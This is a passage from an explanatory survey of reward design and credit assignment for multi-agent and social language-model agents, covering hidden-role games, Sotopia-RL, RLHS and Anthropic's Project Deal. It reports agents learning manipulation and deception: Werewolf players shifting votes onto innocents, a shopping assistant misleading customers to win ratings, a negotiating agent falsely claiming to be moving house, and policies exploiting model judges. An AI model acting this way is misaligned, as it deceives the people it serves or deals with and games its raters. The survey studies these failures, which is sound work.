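The contribution signals that Ben-Gal and Tong tested did not improve accuracy in teams of three agents. They then trained teams of nine on maths problems, with a router that picked at random, and judged ungraded answers by how many others reached the same number. Agents trained on their own contribution beat matching agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward collapsed, while none of those trained on their contribution did. This fits the theory, since each extra agent adds its own random variation to the shared reward.

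The harm from rewarding only the picked agent is less well established in practice. It appeared in all eight of the small systems that Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate exactly, but their measurements on language models were too noisy to confirm it. A random router also removes the bias, so the nine-agent test could not show it.

A developer could instead ask a model to assign the credit. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method in which a language model reads the record of an episode and scores each agent at each step. The model then acts as a rater, and its mistakes enter the training signal.

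### Games with hidden roles

In Avalon and Werewolf, a secret minority misleads the other players through talk and votes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained one player on wins and losses alone while fixed models played the other seats. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 (1 means winning every game) but had fallen to 0.38 by the end of training. A player can judge everyone correctly and still lose because a teammate votes badly.

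The Assassin in the game Avalon was an exception. If the evil side loses the missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side. A model trained only in this role improved steadily with wins and losses as its only reward, because the result depended largely on one guess.

For the other roles, Zhang and colleagues had to reward models directly for correctly guessing the other players' identities. The game program stores those identities, so it can score the guesses. Training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at telling good players from evil ones in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. The largest gains came later in the game, when there was more evidence.

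The researchers then trained all the players on one side together, mainly rewarding them for reading other players and for moving the group's votes in the intended direction. These skills helped them win. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In the nine-player game, it won 72% to 96% of games against nine different models.

Raters who didn't know which model they were judging scored complete games at 2.52 out of 5 after training, up from 1.43. The paper describes these raters as people, but one of its checks treats the model Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator, so many of the ratings may have come from a model.

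The reward for influence is based on votes, whether or not the claims used to win them are true. In one Werewolf experiment, models learned to shift votes from the werewolf to an innocent player. Zhang and colleagues warn that the same training could produce manipulation outside games, and suggest also rewarding accurate beliefs and good results for the group. Outside a game, however, a program rarely has the hidden information needed to check whether beliefs are accurate.

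### How Moonshot AI avoids the problem

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives some details of how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trains its model to work in a group. One copy of the model acts as an orchestrator that creates sub-agents and gives them parts of a task. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator and leaves the sub-agents frozen, which Moonshot says avoids "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training. Because only the orchestrator learns, the reward doesn't need to be divided among the agents, but the sub-agents don't learn to work together.

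According to a post on the Kimi website, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents but often falls back on working alone. Moonshot therefore adds a reward for parallel work early in training. But running more agents at once is only a proxy for finishing sooner. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at the same time, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

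### Whether a team is worth its cost

A team makes more model calls than a single agent, and many comparisons don't account for this. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same number of calls for improving their prompts. The team had a planner, an executor and a critic, all using the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team also needed 1.8 times as many calls per task, and its critic never changed the executor's decision.

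This is a serious objection to adding roles by prompt alone. It applies less to training on a shared reward, because Dylan and colleagues did not change any weights, and a frozen model may be unable to develop different skills for different roles.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *TeamBench* that a team's advantage over a single agent depends on the task. Their planner could read the full requirements but not edit the work, their executor could edit but saw only a summary, and a verifier gave the final verdict. The team scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent on the 20% of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where the single agent scored highest. Part of this pattern may be chance, since a second attempt will usually look better on tasks where the first was unlucky.

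The verifier was the weakest role. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. In a separate experiment, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

### Models trained for one user and placed in a group

Most models in a team were trained on preferences for conversations with a single user. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) examine what happens when such a model advises a group. They focus on methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and prove that the resulting policy is optimal only if the group acts on each message as the adviser intended.

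One task is a logic puzzle with the cards D, A, 4 and 7. The group must turn over as few cards as possible to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the other side. The right choice is A and 7. If the adviser only suggests turning over an odd number, the group may add the 7 but keep the unnecessary 4, so its answer is still wrong even though the suggestion was sound.

The researchers collected comparisons that took the group's reaction into account. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played both the adviser and the group. At each turn, the adviser proposed several messages, and the group answered each one and scored its effect on the group's progress. The highest- and lowest-scoring messages became a preference pair. Even with such data, advisers trained by common methods led to fewer correct results than one trained to allow for reinterpretation. All the groups were simulated, so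 real people might react differently.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. Each team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 1 and 5 points. In a second task, recommending news without misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the results on one task didn't predict those on the other.

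Another Claude model read the agents' records to look for diffusion of responsibility. It recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Single agents did these things more often, and the differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. That figure is rough, because the model reading the records could see how each run had ended. The link was much weaker in the news task.

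Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to edit any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points.

These fixes changed the team's instructions, not the models' training. A shared reward might also teach agents to look beyond their own part of the work, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. The patients are not part of the team, so a shared reward would protect them only if it took them into account. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the program can treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients and still meet its cost goal. Since 28 of the patients have sepsis, a team rewarded only for meeting that goal would leave at least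 half of those 28 untreated.

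## Scoring a whole conversation and dividing the score among its messages

A whole-interaction rating is a single score for a finished conversation, game or deal. The rater doesn't have to guess how the counterpart will answer, because the answers are in the transcript. But the score gives very little information about any one message, and dividing credit among messages is as hard as dividing it among agents. If a negotiator writes ten messages and gets a good deal, some of them helped, some made no difference, and one may have done harm that the counterpart overlooked.

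### Comparing two finished conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* argues for comparing whole conversations, using the example of a seller who opens with a very high price. That message may look like a mistake, but it can be part of a plan that leads to a better sale. To test the idea, the researchers, mostly at Google, trained small models to teach a simulated student and used a larger language model as the rater. The rater compared either two possible replies, by their likely effect on the lesson, or two finished lessons. Teachers trained on finished lessons won 55% of comparisons against teachers trained on single replies when the models had 770 million parameters, and 82% when they had 3 billion.

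The rater was told that in a good lesson the teacher is clear and the student feels free to ask questions and disagree, so the student's experience counted too. In a second test, a car dealer learned from comparisons that favoured whichever conversation ended in the higher price, so only the dealer's result counted. Training on these comparisons gave an average score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training on the price itself.

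The Google method assigns credit with a critic, a network that must learn from many conversations to predict how each one is likely to end. Sotopia-RL (2025) uses a language model to judge from each transcript which messages mattered.

### Role-plays with private goals

Sotopia-RL trains agents in *SOTOPIA*, an environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to test social skills. Two agents play characters from a cast of 40, each with a job, a personality and a secret, in one of 90 scenarios. Each agent knows its own goal but not the other's. In one scenario, the seller of an antique chair is asking $100 and aims to get $90, while the buyer aims to pay $80. On its turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, stay silent or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns.

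A rater then scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the rater considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its own goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its ties with the other agent, and its reputation, improved |
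| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

An agent isn't scored on whether its counterpart's goal is met. A seller who gets $100 for the chair from a buyer hoping to pay $80 can get full marks for goal completion. The buyer's disappointment affects the seller's scores only if the deal damages their relationship or breaks a social rule.

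### How Sotopia-RL splits the score

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, started with conversations between copies of GPT-4o and used the same model to label them:

1. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and scores how far one agent achieved its goal.
2. Looking at the whole conversation and that agent's goal, it rates the importance of each message the agent wrote. A message with no effect on the result gets 0, a moderate effect gets 1 or 2, and a large effect gets 3. The instructions tell it to consider how the counterpart responded and to ignore the quality of the message itself.
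3. A program converts the importance to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the conversation's score.
4. GPT-4o and the program repeat this for relationship and knowledge. The program puts the three sets of rewards on a common scale and averages them.

A key message in a failed conversation therefore still earns something, but less than it would have earned in a successful one.

Yu and colleagues score the three dimensions separately because a message can help without directly advancing the goal. A friendly remark may keep the other person talking, and a question may reveal what they want. An agent rewarded only for advancing its goal may push for it in every message. They also expect a model to answer three narrow questions more reliably than one broad question about how good a message was.

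The labels depend on the whole conversation, which isn't finished when an agent chooses its next message. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model to predict a message's label from the conversation up to that point. They first train the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. They then apply ordinary RLHF to single messages, with 16 alternatives at each point in a conversation, so what the policy learns about later consequences comes from the reward model.

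### A conversation rated 9 out of 10

Suppose Ana wants to borrow Ben's van for the weekend. Ben hesitates, ignores an insult, and agrees when Ana offers to pay for fuel and bring the van back early. The rater gives Ana 9 out of 10 for achieving her goal. The table shows how two methods might divide this score among her five messages.

| Ana's message | Even split | Importance (0–3) | Attributed reward |
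|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ben | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the van | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Calls him stingy | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers fuel and an early return | 1.8 | 3 | 9 |
| Thanks him | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The attributed rewards add up to 12, because Yu and colleagues don't require the total to equal the conversation's score. If they did, the request would get 2.25 and the offer 6.75.

The even split rewards the insult as much as the offer. Other conversations may correct this, since most people react worse to insults, but the model would need many of them to learn the difference. If it practises only with very patient counterparts, it may never learn that insults are less useful.

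The attributed split teaches the model that the offer won Ben over. But it gives both the insult and the greeting zero, so for the goal score, insulting Ben is no worse than greeting him. The relationship score can separate the two if the rater thinks the greeting made Ben friendlier. Even then, the insult can't score below zero in a conversation with a positive score, so a harmful message gets the same score as an irrelevant one.

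### What splitting the score achieved

Yu and colleagues compared their signal with simpler ones on the 14 hardest scenarios. The partner was a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| Training signal | Goal score (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Same reward for every message | 5.61 |
| Whole score to the most important message | 6.64 |
| Attributed shares that add up to the score | 6.74 |
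| Attributed rewards, knowledge only | 6.93 |
| Attributed rewards, goal only | 7.21 |
| Attributed rewards, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Attributed rewards, all three combined | 7.81 |

Giving every message the same reward made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The next two methods did not improve it either, so how the score was divided mattered a great deal. Training on the relationship alone helped the agent reach its goal as much as training on the goal did.

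Another comparison gives the best evidence for waiting until a conversation is over before labelling its messages. The trained model scored 7.81 when GPT-4o saw the whole conversation before labelling each message, and 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each message without seeing what followed.

The benefit of combining three dimensions is less certain. Equal weights gave the 7.81, but doubling any one weight lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, close to the 7.21 for the goal alone. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30. The averages also vary between tests. Yu and colleagues report that their model scored 7.17 in one table and 7.39 in another with GPT-4o as the partner. GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. They also note that the agent from *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reached 7.50 on the hard scenarios, though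 it wrote long reasoning before each message.

Performance on a dimension left out of the reward can get worse. Across all 90 scenarios, the average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the three signals combined, though none of them had this effect alone. For an agent bargaining on someone's behalf, the secret might be the highest price that person can pay.

Like a reward based on the price, this signal favours misleading claims that work, because GPT-4o rates how much a message contributed to the result, not whether it was true. Yu and colleagues warn that current tests may miss the risks of manipulation and deception.

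### Whether people agree with the model judge

A policy can exploit a model judge as it can a reward model. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *SOTOPIA-π*, an earlier method for the same role-plays. GPT-4 scored how well each agent had achieved its own goal, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the high-scoring conversations. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4 rated the trained model almost as high as an agent based on GPT-4 itself (5.71 and 5.89), but human judges saw a wider gap (4.29 and 5.25).

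Yu and colleagues checked Sotopia-RL in the same way. Human annotators scored goal completion in 28 conversations per method, without knowing which method had produced each agent.

| Method | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Attributed rewards, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Attributed rewards, all three combined | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People agreed that attributed rewards improved on the earlier method. But combining the three dimensions raised people's scores by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.60 points when GPT-4o did the scoring.

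Yu and colleagues argue that their agent had not just learned to exploit GPT-4o, because it also did better according to four other models. All five models scored the agent trained on the combined signal higher than the goal-only agent, by 0.56 to 0.90 points. This rules out a quirk of GPT-4o, but not a bias that language models share and people don't, which could be toward longer messages. The combined-signal agent wrote 77 words per message, compared with 52 for the goal-only agent and 37 for the imitation model.

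Model raters are also better at scoring some dimensions than others. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with people's on 200 episodes. For agents played by models, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion and 0.56 for relationship, but only 0.33 for knowledge and 0.22 for secrets. Newer models may do better. Yu and colleagues had four people rate the importance of each message in 20 conversations. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, while the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93.

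### Long transcripts and the listener's score

Using human raters instead of models is expensive, and the raters may lose concentration over a long transcript. Wang and colleagues had people judge only the hard scenarios because judging all 90 would have cost too much. None of these studies measured fatigue, but human raters in the original Sotopia study agreed only moderately with each other, even though no episode was longer than 20 turns.

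One reply is to ask someone who took part in the conversation and so doesn't have to read it afterwards. Visitors to public comparison sites already vote on conversations they have just had, and participants in two Anthropic markets rated deals agents had made for them.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) combines this kind of rating with automatic attribution. It uses 1,656 recorded video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, the participants reported how positive or negative they had felt. A language model then divided the listener's score among the speaker's messages. The shares had to add up to the total but could be negative, so Ana's insult might get −2, her request 2 and her offer 9.

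In this study, the score measured how the counterpart felt, not whether the speaker achieved a goal. If Ben had felt hurt but lent the van anyway, Sotopia-RL's goal score would still be 9, but his own rating might be low. One version of the method also gave the model descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice. In one call, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. The text-only version treated the question as neutral or slightly positive, but the version with these descriptions gave it a negative share.

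Training a Llama 2 model with the divided scores produced modest gains. The researchers showed crowd workers replies from several systems and asked which they would like to talk to again. The workers chose the model trained with the listener's reactions 21% of the time and the untrained one 16%. They judged single replies, and they chose the reply that a person had really given only 8% of the time, so we can learn little from the test about how a half-hour conversation would feel. The researchers also warn that small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the attributed rewards considerably.

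### People choosing each step

If people judge every decision as it comes up, developers don't have to divide a score. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, did this for 30 simulated social events, each with four to eight agents that had their own goals. A host had most of the event's details, and the others had to find them out by talking.

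Each annotator controlled two or three agents. Whenever an agent had to make a decision, GPT-4o proposed three options, and the annotator picked one or wrote a better one. The decisions included what to say, what to do, and internal steps such as judging how important a memory was. Eight software engineers produced 57,239 preference pairs in four weeks. About 18% of the pairs concerned dialogue, 34% actions, and 39% the importance of memories.

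Gao and colleagues told the annotators to judge competence, meaning whether an option was possible, suited the time and place, fitted what the agent knew, and advanced that agent's own goal. The other agents' goals did not count. The annotators had to decide from the information available to the agent, without knowing how the event would turn out.

People chose the option that GPT-4o ranked first in 35% of dialogue decisions and 29% of memory decisions, close to the rate of about 33% expected by chance. GPT-4o agreed with people much more closely when it rated finished conversations for Yu and colleagues. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, since three options from the same model may differ very little, but the contrast suggests that a model rater is a poor substitute for people in this kind of decision.

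Gao and colleagues trained three open models on these choices and tested them on ten new events. Two language models judged the results on a five-point scale. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for staying in character and advancing its goal rose from 2.28 to 2.84 after it imitated the chosen options, and to 3.08 after it also learned from the rejected ones. Agents controlled by people scored 3.25. In a separate analysis of a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of time agents spent coordinating the event rose from 8% to 36%, and the share spent misleading others, for example by spreading wrong details, fell from 8% to 2%.

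In one test, an agent called Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and no one came. After training, she told other agents about the event, they passed the news on, and most of the agents attended.

Local choices can therefore improve the final result, at least when the annotators know what a sensible next step looks like. Gao and colleagues suggest combining their data with whole-event scores, but they did not compare the two. Each decision had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often two people would have made the same choice.

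### Rating after the consequences are known

The end of a conversation may be too early to score it. Ana gets 9 out of 10 when Ben agrees to lend the van, although she might bring it back late and damaged. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. If the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, the assistant can say so or falsely recommend one of them. A customer who rates the conversation right away may prefer the false answer.

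The customer's rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant's words influence that expectation. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising false hopes. In simulations, customers' satisfaction kept rising during training while their actual results got worse.

Liang and colleagues solve this by delaying the rating. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. It says which of two conversations it preferred only after the simulation reveals whether the product has the required feature. The simulated result depends on the product, not on how the assistant described it, so the assistant can't improve the result by exaggerating. In both versions, the rater judged only the customer's satisfaction, not the shop's profit.

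They then tested two assistants with 200 people. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
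| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received nearly identical immediate ratings, but one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to mislead customers without being told to.

This method is harder to apply to a negotiation. A product's features stay the same whatever the assistant says about them, but a counterpart's later behaviour depends on how the agent treated them. A simulation would have to predict whether an insulted seller will deliver on time or do business with the buyer again. If the simulated seller is too forgiving, training will reward insults. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

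### Luck and skill

Knowing the result can also mislead a rater. If Ben had been less patient, the same insult might have ended the conversation, and Ana's later offer would have earned nothing. GPT-4o rates a message's importance using only the conversation that took place. It never replays the conversation without the message, which would be like measuring a team's result without one of its agents.

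The partner can change a score as much as training does. Yu and colleagues' agent scored 7.75 with the imitation model as its partner but 6.38 with DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because its partner, Llama 2, kept ignoring its questions. A rater who compared only the final scores would blame GPT-4 for the failure.

As in teams, some of the luck averages out over many conversations, so one forgiven insult has little effect on the score Sotopia-RL's reward model predicts for the next insult. This works only if the counterparts in the training data are as varied as those the agent will meet. All of Yu and colleagues' training conversations were between copies of GPT-4o.

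A more direct remedy is to continue the conversation from each of two alternative messages and compare the endings. The Google researchers tried this with their simulated teacher, but a model judge preferred the teacher trained on complete lessons in 59% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that estimates made this way become outdated as training changes how the teacher continues the lesson.

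## What people say about deals their agents made: two Anthropic markets

An agent's principal usually takes no part in the negotiation but has to live with the deal. The principal is an obvious candidate to rate it, because principals know what they wanted and judging a few purchases takes much less time than reading transcripts. Anthropic set up two markets in which Claude agents traded on behalf of the company's employees. After the first, it asked the employees what they thought of the results. In the second, it had them rank ten books and checked how well their agents could guess the order.

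### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week of trading in December 2025 among 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped their agent's instructions. Everyone had $100 to spend, which they received afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales.

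The agents traded in a channel of the office chat software, where a program picked them at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language, followed no set bargaining procedure, and never asked the people they represented for approval.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the other three markets were only for comparison. In the real market, agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

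Before learning which market was real, participants saw the results of all four and filled in a survey. They rated individual deals for fairness and satisfaction and ranked the four bundles of items their agents had bought and sold. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

### Better prices, similar ratings

The table shows how much difference the stronger model made. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal.

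| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Principal's satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

A few dollars mattered in a market where the median price was $12. Participants averaged between five and six deals each, so a weaker agent cost its principal roughly $15 through worse prices, and it also missed some deals. The gap could be much larger on a single item, such as a broken folding bike that an Opus agent sold for $65 and a Haiku agent sold to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have been better at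 finding good opportunities.

Fairness ratings were nearly identical for deals made by Opus agents, which averaged 4.05, and Haiku agents, which averaged 4.06. On this scale, 1 means unfair to one party, 7 means unfair to the other, and 4 means balanced. An average near 4 could come from lopsided deals that cancel out, such as one rated 2 and another rated 6, but these averages don't suggest that people with the weaker agent felt cheated.

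The rankings of whole bundles are harder to interpret because the survey was too small to distinguish a weak preference from none. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle from Opus and 11 the bundle from Haiku. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. The result would have passed the usual 5% significance test only if at least 20 had preferred the Opus bundle. Even if 61% of people, the share seen here, really do prefer the stronger agent's bundle, a sample of 28 would pass that test less than one time in five.

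Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. The satisfaction ratings fall in between, because a gap of 0.22, with a margin of error of about 0.5, is consistent with a modest real difference.

### Why the ratings might miss the difference

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes the similar ratings to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That explanation fits an ordinary market well but Project Deal less well, because the survey showed participants the results of all four markets. Someone whose bike sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another could see both prices. If ratings barely reflected the difference even then, ratings from people who see only one result would probably reflect it even less.

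Another possibility is that price was a small part of what people cared about. The bundles contained different items, and a participant could reasonably give up $15 to get the lamp or the books they liked better. In that case, the 11 people who preferred Haiku's bundle were not mistaken. The survey results don't show whether this is true, because nobody recorded how much each person valued each item.

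The raters may also have been generous, because they had volunteered for an experiment run by their employer, using their employer's product, and the other parties were colleagues. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Strangers with more at stake than a $12 purchase might judge the price more critically.

Customers' ratings of commercial agents would be harder to interpret than the ratings in this survey, because a commercial agent would normally report on its own deals, whereas the researchers presented the results in Project Deal. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. The decisions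 had more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong to agree. But if customers defer to their agents in the same way, a favourable rating may partly reflect how well the agent explained the deal.

### What a reward model would learn from these answers

Anthropic did not train any model on the survey, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate of how little a reward model could have learned from it about bargaining skill. If the reward model's only input were which Claude model negotiated each bundle, training on the 28 rankings would make it score Opus higher by ln(17/11), or about 0.44. Its average loss would be 0.670 per comparison, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. The rankings therefore depended almost entirely on things other than which model did the bargaining.

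If the 61% preference is real, a sample of about 170 people instead of 28 would usually show it clearly, and developers routinely collect many thousands of comparisons. More fairness ratings would not help, because they differ by only 0.01. A reward model trained on them would treat the bike sold for $38 and the bike sold for $65 as equally good work. It would not learn that a better price had been available, which is the main thing a principal would want a negotiator to know.

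Training would then strengthen whatever people do notice. One participant asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing and counteroffer. A rater can judge that kind of performance quickly. Nobody has tested whether such charm raises ratings, but if it does, training for higher ratings would reinforce it.

Ratings of completed deals also leave out deals that never happened. Haiku's principals made about two fewer deals each, so a reward model trained only on completed deals would miss the largest and most certain difference between the two agents. Rankings of whole bundles do include the missed deals, which is one reason to prefer them.

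Price is also an incomplete measure of how good a deal is. One agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. A formula that rewarded low prices might have scored this purchase highly, but the owner would see the problem at once. Another participant told the interviewer that he wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler" and hoped to help other people take up hobbies. An agent that did what he asked would earn less money and look like a worse negotiator. His idea of a good result included a good result for the other party, and only he could have supplied that information.

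A higher price also doesn't mean that the market as a whole did better, because the buyer paid the extra $2.68 that an Opus seller earned. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, though the two averages cover different items. Some of the extra deals Opus made may also have been ones that other people would otherwise have made. If Opus had mainly created new trades, the real market, where everyone had Opus, should have closed more deals than the other three. It closed 186, while the others, one of which was also all-Opus, averaged about 199.

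Some of what agents do doesn't show up in prices or in ratings of results. Two agents took a long time to arrange for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One of the agents excused a slow reply by falsely saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead, and a rating of the outing would give the agent no reason to stop inventing such details.

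### Books, and a ranking to check against

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) let the researchers score agents without asking people whether they were satisfied. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and traded on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

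Participants also ranked ten books according to their interests, and their agents ranked the same books using what they had learned in the chat. The researchers then checked whether each agent had put each pair of books in the same order as its participant. The agents matched the participants on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but it is still a weak basis for trading, because better haggling does not help an agent that is pursuing the wrong book. A swap pleases both people only if each prefers the book they receive to the one they give up. If each agent judged its own person's preference correctly 61% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right in only 37% of swaps, compared with 25% if they guessed.

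The market's results fit this arithmetic. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. This matters for credit assignment. Someone who comes home with a dull book will give the agent a low rating, and training on that rating would make its bargaining moves less likely, even though the fault lay in the interview. Comparing the agent's ranking with the person's own separates interview errors from bargaining errors. A developer could use the share of matching pairs to train the interviewer to ask better questions, and score the trading by how well the agent did on the preferences it had been given.

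A ranking is also easier to reuse than a survey. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. People would soon tire of rating dozens of imaginary outcomes, but a program can check any number of them against a stored ranking, at least for the books on the list. Because every participant supplies a ranking, the same data can show how well a market served them all.

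The ranking records which books people expect to like, and they may change their minds after they start reading. Delayed ratings were designed to fix this. A ranking would also be hard to produce for many real purchases. People can rank ten books in a few minutes, but few could do the same for ten insurance contracts, and much of the reason for having an agent is to get help with difficult decisions.

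### Tough agents and warm agents

Telling agents how to negotiate made little difference in Project Deal. Some participants asked for hard bargaining, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for those prices, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less than other buyers. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that the way people prompt their agents has an effect, and 69 participants are too few to rule out a small one. But in Project Swap's repeated trading floors, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

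Instructions made a clearer difference in a much larger competition run by researchers at MIT. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other one, for a total of over 120,000 negotiations. They negotiated the price of a chair and, in two exercises with several terms each, a lease and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs.

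Warm agents reached deals more often in all three settings. In the lease and the job offer, they also earned more points for themselves overall. But when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only completed deals, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more. A developer who asked principals to rate only their completed deals, as with the fairness question in Project Deal, would therefore risk training agents to be cold, while scoring failed negotiations as well would favour warmth.

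The competition also collected the counterpart's opinion, which neither Anthropic market centred on. After each negotiation, the other agent described its impression of the talks, and warm agents received better ratings. Such a signal gives an agent some reason to care how the other side fares, but it could also reward an agent for being pleasant while taking everything. Warm agents did not do this on average. They took less from each deal, so the ratings can't show whether counterparts were responding to the tone or to the terms.

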